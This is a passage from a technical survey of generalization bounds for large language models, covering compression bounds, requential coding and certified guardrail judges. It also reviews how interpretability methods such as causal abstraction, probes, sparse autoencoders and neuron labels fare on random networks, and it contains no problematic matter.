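Another obstacle is that the tokens in a document depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) treated each document as a single example. This left far fewer examples than weights, so they needed extreme compression. They wrote the change in each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), then generated the entries of those matrices from a short vector, as in the image work. The bounds were informative for models with more than 800 million weights and were better for larger models, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

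A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), removed the need for such severe compression by treating tokens instead of documents as the data points. At each position, it compares the loss on the actual token with the expected loss on a token redrawn after the same context. Given the earlier text, these differences have mean zero, so they form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality then gives the same kind of margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent samples.

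The number of examples then becomes very large. Rounding the 70 billion weights of Meta's LLaMA2-70B to 2 bits each gives a model of 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the Amber dataset. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.1, the margin is about 3.6 bits per token, while uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for publicly available LLaMA models up to this size, without changing how Meta had trained them. They also found that compression damaged a model's recall of memorized facts sooner than its recognition of regular patterns.

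The bound limits a weaker quantity than ordinary test loss, though. This quantity averages over the contexts in the training text and redraws only the next token, so the bound does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can usually follow a given context, so a model that had only memorized the actual ones would do badly. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of about 98 percent with accuracy on other tasks. This is modest evidence, since the models come from one family and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well.

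### Bounds that improve with scale

For a fixed amount of computation, a language model does best when the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, at about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained this way. For a model with N weights at b bits each and D training tokens, they proved that

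loss of the compressed model ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

where C is (N/D) · b ln 2 plus a negligible term. The loss is now in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The loss on the left is again an average over training contexts with the next token redrawn. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) is the price of smoothing, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights. The earlier token bound grew with √C times the range of the loss. Here the largest term grows with C, which is smaller because C is below 1.

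Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, which makes C about 1/9. The training loss is around 2 nats, and the four terms added to it are 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. The bound is therefore about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. The model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13 percent on the training text, and the theorem guarantees a typical probability of about 2 percent.

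They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with public training data and checkpoints, at 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it could not be quantized successfully. The bound improved with model size, but the two biggest added terms, C ln V and √(2C), did not shrink, because bits per weight and tokens per weight stayed the same. The improvement came from the training loss and the two small terms.

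Finzi and colleagues argued that C also falls with scale. They estimated how much information training puts into the weights from the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. By this estimate, the information grows roughly as the square root of N, so larger models store less per weight. However, the estimate doesn't correspond to a decodable code, and a bound computed from it is not proven.

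### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplied a valid code with the same behaviour. It builds on *prequential coding*, which transmits a model by transmitting its training. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, and both sides then train on that batch, so their models stay identical for the next one. Repeating this for every batch gives the receiver the trained weights without the sender transmitting them directly. The code's length is the sum of the losses during training, and most of it encodes the exact wording of the text, which no model could predict. For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the weights at 32 bits each.

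Requential coding avoids this cost by not sending the real text. The *student* is the model to be described. The *teacher*, usually a network of the same design, trains on real data, and the receiver never needs it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to draw the same list of candidate batches from the student.
2. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
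3. The sender transmits the candidate's position in the list.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the chosen batch, and the sender trains the teacher on real data.

The second and third steps are an instance of *relative entropy coding*. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 75 percent. The sender goes through a shared list of tosses drawn from the student, accepting every head and one in three tails on average. The first accepted toss is then heads 75 percent of the time, matching the teacher. Transmitting a particular toss from the teacher would take 0.81 bits on average. With a more efficient rule and many tosses per message, sending the position in the list takes little more than the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.19 bits per toss.

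For teacher Qₜ and student Pₜ at step t, the expected length of the whole code is at most

Σₜ [ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 ] bits.

A batch contains more than 100,000 tokens, so the first term makes up nearly all of the total. The formula does not include the number of weights because the receiver recreates them by repeating the training. The message encodes only the teacher's corrections to the student's predictions. When the two models agree, a batch takes a few bits to encode, even if its text is highly unpredictable.

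Teacher and student begin with the same weights and learn in similar ways, which keeps their predictions close. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and trained it on real data until it recovered its previous loss. They did not update the student during this recovery, so the recovery added no bits to the code.

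With these codes, larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. An ensemble of eight networks also had a shorter description than a single network with the same loss. The codes were short for models trained on random strings, longer for those trained on images and longest for those trained on text, so code length reflects what a model can learn from the data rather than how unpredictable the data are.

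Qiu and colleagues used the new code length in the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, for models with up to a billion weights. Compute-optimal models needed about one bit per weight. With 20 tokens per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000, and Σ at 0.27, the value it approaches in large Pythia models, going from 4 bits to 1 bit per weight lowers the theorem's margin from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. On web text, the new bound was better than the one for an ordinary model at 4 bits per weight, even if rounding is assumed to lose no accuracy. For models that predict text one character at a time, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights, compared with a loss of 4.6 nats for guessing.

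The number of bits per weight also fell steadily with size. If that trend continues, the certified gap goes to zero as models grow, but the curve was fitted to only five models. When models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, as one would expect.

Nobody could transmit a large model this way in practice, because the sender would have to search through too many candidates. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of half a million tokens takes about 26,000 bits to encode, which means searching through roughly 2^26,000 candidates. The bound requires only that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues find its length by sampling batches directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They estimate that the actual length would almost certainly be within 1 percent of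 the length they report.

A more serious limitation is that the code describes the student. Certifying an already trained model therefore requires distilling it into a student, and the resulting bound covers only that student, not the original model.

### Paying only for the update

A company that adapts a pretrained model can treat it as fixed beforehand and describe only the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* for training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests. Their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 4 billion weights.

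Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update. They then distilled it into a student whose update uses 16 trainable numbers per adapted weight matrix, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The reward depends on chance in two ways, because the questions are drawn at random and the model samples its answers. To make the Occam argument cover both sources of randomness, they rewrote the sampling as a fixed function of the question, the model and random noise that does not depend on the model.

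Zhu and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million training questions in each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below the student's. In mathematics, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to an update of less than a kilobyte. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. When they trained the tiny update directly, without a teacher, the bounds were 15 points worse on average.

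A held-out bound would again be tighter, since 4,096 fresh questions give a margin of 1.9 points. The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the training questions, but the general-knowledge set includes MMLU and other public benchmarks, which the model's pretraining data may well contain. The guarantee would not hold for questions that had influenced the base model.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* takes this compression much further. The judges are guardrail models that classify text as safe or harmful. The smallest update has one trainable number per layer. In a 32-layer model, these numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each, but the scale factors needed to decode them take another 512. Sharing one scale factor across all layers cuts the description from 576 bits to 80.

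On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, judges with shared-scale updates had certified error rates of 16.9 to 22.6 percent. Ordinary LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and all their bounds were vacuous. The shared-scale judges' test error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges. The certificate applies to the judge that the user deploys, because that judge uses the rounded update. On another benchmark, even 792 examples were enough for an informative bound.

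With 300,000 examples, an 80-bit description adds only about one percentage point to the Occam bound, so the bound consists mostly of the judge's measured error. It shows that a tiny adjustment did not overfit. The ability to recognize harmful text came from earlier training, which adds nothing to the bound, just as learning a prior from data adds nothing.

### Whether compressibility explains generalization

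Wilson makes the broadest claim for these bounds, arguing that deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The bounds depend on the prior probability of the function that training selects, not on the size of the function class, so the class can be arbitrarily large as long as the learner prefers simple functions when they fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*.

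Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial of very high degree, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the penalty pushes the higher coefficients to zero and the model fits a line. If the data are pure noise, the same model uses the higher powers and fits the noise exactly. A model as well understood as a polynomial can therefore memorize random data and still generalize on structured data, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Wilson also reproduces their experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older kind of statistical model.

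This is a good answer to the claim that memorization and generalization cannot coexist, but a less complete explanation of why deep networks generalize. The polynomial's training explicitly favors low powers, whereas no explicit penalty on file size makes a neural network compressible. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy a greater share of the space of weights in larger networks, so training is more likely to find them, but he calls the reason for this stronger preference an open question. Finzi and colleagues similarly write that their argument "falls short of explaining *why* the complexity is low". The bounds reduce the question of why networks generalize to the question of why training finds networks with short descriptions.

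Compressibility is also sufficient but not necessary for generalization. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier generalizes well, but its exact description is long because its weights store the noise from every training example.

Description length also depends on the code. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) object that a code for weights gives separate descriptions to sets of weights that behave identically. It can also assign the same length to two deployments that behave differently because they round intermediate results differently. They propose adding up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input. If two of three equally likely implementations behave the same way, that behaviour has a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3, and its description is one bit shorter.

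One test used a tiny task and a model with nine binary weights and two levels of activation precision. Specifying an implementation took 10 bits, while specifying its behaviour took 8.4. The task had only 125 possible inputs, so all of them could be checked. Nobody can list every equivalent implementation of a full language model, so the method counts only those whose equivalence can be established and uses fresh inputs to bound the remaining differences.

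## Explanations that fit random networks

Zhang and colleagues showed that a deep network can fit random labels, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence of learning. Interpretability researchers test their methods in a similar way. They randomize a network's weights, which destroys whatever the network had learned, and check whether the method still finds an explanation. Several widely used methods still find one. Theorists have analysed causal abstraction, one of these methods, in particular detail.

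### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. For example, the schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, notes whether there is a carry, and includes the carry when adding the tens. The carry is an intermediate variable. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the intermediate variable's value in the base run with its value in the source run. In an example from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. The intervention removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81.

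If a network implements this algorithm, the same operation on its activations should have the same effect. But a network rarely stores a variable such as the carry in a single neuron. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a list of new coordinates, some of which they reserve for the carry. The intervention on the network has four steps:

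1. Run the network on both inputs and record the layer's activations.
2. Apply φ to both activation vectors.
3. Replace the base's carry coordinates with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse of φ, put the result back into the network, and let it finish its run on the base.

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network's output then matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually find φ by gradient descent, adjusting it to maximize this accuracy while the network's weights stay fixed. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some φ gives a match for every pair. This definition allows φ to be any kind of function, but in practice most researchers have used rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along straight directions.

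### A map that does all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition rules out almost nothing if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
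- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable a place of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, if rounding is ignored, a transformer with random initial weights meets the second condition with probability 1.

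The proof constructs φ in two stages. The first stage covers the activation vectors that actual inputs produce. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each vector a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole input, including whether there is a carry.

The second stage of the proof deals with swaps. Suppose the carry coordinate comes from 18 + 11 and the others come from 27 + 64. No real input produces this combination, so φ's inverse can send it anywhere. The proof sends it to an activation vector from which the network outputs 81. Uncountably many activation vectors produce each output, so there are always enough unused ones to keep φ invertible.

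The network contributes only the ability to output 81 from some state. The map φ is in effect a lookup table with the right answer for every swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

They then tested whether maps like this can be learned. One test used two equivalent ways of computing a logical function, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)". They trained a small network specifically to use the first. When the map was a rotation, interchange accuracy at the network's second layer was about 100 percent for the first algorithm and 75 percent for the other. With a more flexible map, a reversible neural network, the difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the network used.

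Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the object was named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task in training. But with flexible maps, *randomly initialized* models of every size reached 100 percent interchange accuracy.

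A model that cannot do a task can still score perfectly on it, because the measure counts only outputs after a swap, not the model's answers on ordinary sentences. A swap nearly always creates an activation vector that no sentence produces, and φ can be chosen so that this vector leads to the right name.

The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used to train φ. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100 percent and the rotation did reasonably well.

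### Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's output, can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomized. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews this and many later cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

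A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In a small example from the *Dead Salmons* paper, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a random network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this kind of result. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's label, so if it does about as well on the random labels as on the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the network.

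Sparse autoencoders have no labels to fit, but they too can produce readable features from a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with versions with random weights, and with a control that gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every word. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

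In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more clearly in the smallest models. A random network still passes on which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe correctly, so the high scores for random weights were not exactly mistakes. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, a difference the description score did not capture.

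In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they froze the columns of W₂, which are the directions that features write to, at random values. In another, they froze W₁, which determines when each feature switches on. In a third, milder baseline, they let the columns of W₂ move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or more.

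On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, the baselines nearly matched full training. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for predicting a feature's activity from its description, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features. But the editing result comes from the mildest baseline, which is far from purely random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so learning can supply up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length. With W₂ or W₁ completely frozen, the editing score was only about 0.6, and the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to about 0.6. The usual scores therefore do fall when parts are fully random, but some fall only slightly.

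Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

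### Many explanations for one network

Even a fully trained network can have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also be causally aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. Statisticians call an explanation *non-identifiable* when other explanations fit the evidence equally well.

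Redundancy is one reason many different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network computes something in ten steps and has two interchangeable neurons for each step, either of which is enough. A circuit with one neuron per step reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and removing any of its neurons breaks it. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such circuits, all equally small and equally faithful, so choosing the simplest faithful circuit does not settle which one is right. The *Dead Salmons* paper reports that many incompatible circuits also remained in the exhaustive experiments after selection for both faithfulness and size.

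Whether this matters depends on the guarantee. A theorem that limits how often a circuit's outputs differ from the network's holds for whichever of the 1,024 circuits the analyst picked. But if the analyst disables one neuron to prevent a harmful behaviour, its partner will still produce it.

### How far the comparison with random labels goes

The tests resemble the random-label experiment to different degrees, because they randomize different things.

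| Test | What someone fits | What it has to match | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on random labels | The network's weights | The training labels | The labels |
| Probe on Hewitt and Liang's control | The probe's weights | A label for each word | The labels |
| Alignment map on an untrained network | The map φ | The algorithm's outputs after swaps | The network's weights |
| Sparse autoencoder on a random network | The autoencoder's weights | The network's activations | The network's weights |
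| Saliency map of a random network | Nothing | Nothing | The network's weights |

Hewitt and Liang's control is almost the same experiment as Zhang and colleagues', with the probe in place of the network. Saliency maps are the least similar case because they aren't fitted to data, so excess capacity can't explain why they look plausible. The problem is that some of them depend too little on the network's weights.

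In causal abstraction, the set of allowed maps corresponds to the hypothesis class, the algorithm's outputs are the labels, and interchange accuracy measures the fit. The labels follow the same rule whether or not the network has been trained, so they are not random. Random weights only scramble the map's input, without losing information. This is closer to the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which leaves a real pattern to learn, than to training on random labels.

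Fresh images expose a classifier trained on random labels because it fails on them, but the map for the untrained Pythia models did not fail on fresh sentences. A perfect score on 10,000 independent fresh pairs would certify, with 95 percent confidence, an interchange accuracy of at least 98.8 percent. This bound would be valid and far from vacuous, but it could not support the claim that the network implements the algorithm, because the same bound would hold for an untrained network that cannot do the task.

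Ordinary overfitting occurs too. In another task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to align a small network with an algorithm that first copies part of the input. The map scored over 99 percent on its training pairs when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 percent when there were 1.28 million. A held-out test would catch this overfitting, but it would not reveal that an accurate measure is measuring something other than what the researcher wants to know.

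### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, the scores of rotations followed the model's actual ability much more closely, coming near 100 percent only after full training. But rotations may miss real mechanisms, since some networks appear to store information in curved forms, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Unrestricted maps, however, can find mechanisms that don't exist. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

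Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that linear maps can also find mechanisms that a model does not have. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (+1) but connects to nothing later in the model. Suppose another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Its value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", and positive values produce a plural verb. An analyst runs the model on "the man" and replaces its value along the diagonal between the neuron and this direction with the value from "the woman". The two inputs differ by 2 on the neuron, and the swap splits this difference equally, so each coordinate rises by 1. The verb coordinate goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model now predicts "are" instead of "is". The model therefore appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb, although the gender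 neuron has no effect.

They call such a combination a *parasite feature* and prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. They also found a likely example in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in this model, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates appeared to succeed. Deleting those two dimensions from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model adds almost as well without them. This is strong evidence of a parasite feature but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

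Researchers disagree about whether such results are illusions. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar effect involving directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions, so an intervention that uses them can still be faithful. This reply is less convincing for parasite features that link unrelated concepts, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number.

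### Charging for complexity and comparing with chance

Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalize their description length. Suppose an analyst fits a map from a layer of 1,024 neurons using a million independent pairs, each with two possible answers. At 2 bits per number, a single direction takes about 2,000 bits to describe, which gives the Occam bound a margin of 2.7 points. A subspace of 512 dimensions takes about 524,000 bits, which raises the margin to 43 points. With that subspace, even a perfect score on the fitted pairs would guarantee an interchange accuracy of only 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

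Description length could also help to compare networks. The untrained Pythia model needed a more complex map than the trained one to reach the same score, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. One option is to measure both in bits, as Elena Voita and Ivan Titov did for probes in 2020. The result would still depend on the choice of code, and a parasite feature that needs only one or two directions would add very few bits.

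A random baseline deals more directly with untrained networks. The *Dead Salmons* paper recommends rerunning the whole method on randomized copies of the network and treating the comparison with the trained network as a statistical test. With 20 copies, the p-value is one more than the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network, divided by 21. If the trained network beats them all, p is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. If every copy also scores 100 percent, as the untrained Pythia models did, p is 1 and the score is no evidence of learning.

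The paper calls this "a low bar" and suggests further comparisons, such as randomizing a single block of the network or using a partly trained version. The supposed carry variable in Llama would probably pass the basic test, because an untrained model is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes a sum by ten.

### When the evidence can single out an explanation

Identifiability results instead state conditions under which only one explanation fits. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. They draw on *causal representation learning*, which studies when an algorithm can recover the underlying variables that produced its data.

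One of their examples is an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under the theorem's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies the conditions under which an intervention on a block of learned coordinates corresponds to an intervention on a single concept.

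For most current methods, nobody has proved that the explanation is unique, and in the cases researchers have checked exhaustively, it usually was not. When several explanations fit, the *Dead Salmons* paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. More varied interventions can rule some of them out. In the network with ten duplicated steps, disabling neurons in pairs would reveal the redundancy that disabling them one at a time misses.

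## Sample-based guarantees for neuron labels and circuits

A neuron label is one of the simplest explanations to certify, because it usually comes from a list. Automated tools show a vision network thousands of images, record when a neuron fires, and choose the concept, such as "signage" or "reptiles", that best fits the pattern. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes this as machine learning in reverse, because labelling searches for a human concept that matches part of a network, while training searches for a network that matches human labels. The list of concepts is then the hypothesis class, so the bound for finite classes applies.

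### Labelling a neuron

Let f(x) be 1 if the neuron fires on image x and 0 otherwise, and let c(x) be 1 if the image shows concept c. Write s(c) for the true similarity between the neuron and the concept, by whatever measure the analyst prefers, and ŝ(c) for the similarity on n sample images. Yan and colleagues prove that, for independent samples and a finite list C, with probability at least 1 − δ,

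|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in C,

where r(δ) is a margin that holds for a single concept with probability at least 1 − δ. If the measure is accuracy, the share of images on which f and c agree, Hoeffding's inequality gives

r(δ/|C|) = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.023. The concept with the highest measured accuracy then has a true accuracy within 0.046 of the best concept on the list, since its measured accuracy may be 0.023 too high and the best concept's may be 0.023 too low.

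A longer list of candidate labels increases the margin only slightly. CLIP-Dissect, one of the tools they test, can choose from 20,000 English words, which raises the margin only to 0.026. Even if a language model wrote each label freely, using 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin would be about 0.105. The theorem also covers probes and sparse autoencoder features, because it requires only a number for each input.

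### A tight bound on the wrong measure

The margin depends heavily on the similarity measure. One simulation by Yan and colleagues uses a neuron that fires on 5 percent of images and a concept that appears in 0.1 percent of them. The probabilities are as follows.

| | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | 0.9499 | 0.0001 |
| Neuron fires | 0.0491 | 0.0009 |

The next table applies their formulas to this concept, again with 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence.

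| Measure | What it measures | True value | Images that count | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often neuron and concept agree | 95.1% | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| Precision | How often the concept is present when the neuron fires | 1.8% | 500 | 10.3 |
| Recall | How often the neuron fires when the concept is present | 90% | 10 | 73 |
| Intersection over union | Among images with either, the share with both | 1.8% | 501 | 10.3 |

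Accuracy has by far the tightest margin, but it is nearly useless here. More than 98 percent of the images that activate the neuron do not show the concept. Accuracy is high only because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent, and a label that applied to no image would be 95.0 percent accurate. Precision has a wider margin but is more useful, since it shows that the label fits at most about 12 percent of the images that activate the neuron. Recall would show whether the neuron reliably detects the concept, but ten positive images are too few to determine that.

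Yan and colleagues found in simulation that accuracy converged fastest for both common and rare concepts. They suggest switching measures when one converges slowly on the available data. An analyst who followed this advice without considering what each measure captures could switch from recall to accuracy for a rare concept and get a tight guarantee that reveals almost nothing about whether the neuron detects it.

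The motivating example shows another limit. A neuron in a chest X-ray model responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images, but it appears to detect cloudy areas of the lung. If the markings and the cloudy areas occur together in the sample, the wrong label scores well on every measure in the table, and the theorem certifies the score. More images from the same hospitals would tighten the guarantee without correcting the label.

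### Relabelling with resampled images

Yan and colleagues also ask whether a different sample of images would have produced a different label. They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement. They make 100 resampled data sets, label the neuron with each, and count how often each label appears. They then report a set of labels, adding them from most to least common until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

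The table shows how often the winning label appeared, averaged over neurons, for two labelling tools and three image classifiers.

| Image classifier | Labels from CLIP-Dissect | Labels from NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% |

NetDissect was the more stable tool on two of the networks but much the less stable one on ConvNeXt, where it took about seven labels to cover 90 percent of the runs. Reporting a single label for a ConvNeXt neuron would have hidden most of that variation.

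The theorem accompanying this method is less convincing than the measurements. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is on the list and is more accurate than every other by some gap Δ. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, Δ has to be about 0.046 for a single run to be reliable 95 percent of the time. Two concepts that each appear in one image in a thousand can differ in accuracy by at most 0.002, and at that gap a reliable run would take 5.3 million images.

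The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are misleading, most of the runs can make the same mistake, and adding more runs will not help. The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the probability. The vote counts are therefore best read as a useful measure of instability, not as a guarantee that the set contains the right label.

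### The Sparse Semantic Dimension

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use interpretable features to bound the loss of a whole language model. They take a trained model and a trained sparse autoencoder, and replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This gives a proxy model. The autoencoder has m features, and P of them, the *pool*, switch on at least once in a calibration set of text. There are at most (em/P)^P possible pools of that size, and the logarithm of this number is the *Sparse Semantic Dimension*:

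SSD = P ln(em/P).

The rest of the argument resembles a compression bound, with a list of features in place of a compressed file. With probability at least 1 − δ over N fresh text sequences,

true loss of the model ≤ measured loss of the proxy + reconstruction gap + ηB + B√( (SSD + ln(2/δ)) / 2N ) + B√( ln(4/δ) / 2N ).

The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss between the model and the proxy. η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and B is the largest possible loss once the predictions are mixed with uniform guessing.

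They tested the bound on GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Gemma-2B (2 billion). They used 6,250 sequences of web text to find the pool and another 70,000, each 32 tokens long, to compute the bound. The figures are in bits per token.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of the proxy | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Cost of features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
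| Dimension term | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Bound, including a final term of about 0.1 | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| Loss of uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Both bounds are informative, though GPT-2's only barely. The dimension term makes up nearly half of each, and most of it is unnecessary. GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so the explanation is hardly sparse by the formula's measure. Listing the 186 excluded features instead would take about 1,090 nats rather than 24,600 and would lower the bound to about 9.4 bits. Since Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose the pool using separate text, the bound didn't need a term for that choice at all.

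They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound, which is below 8 bits with their numbers for GPT-2. They defend their own bound by arguing that it attributes generalization to the compressibility of the model's internal representations, whereas the direct bound treats the model as a black box.

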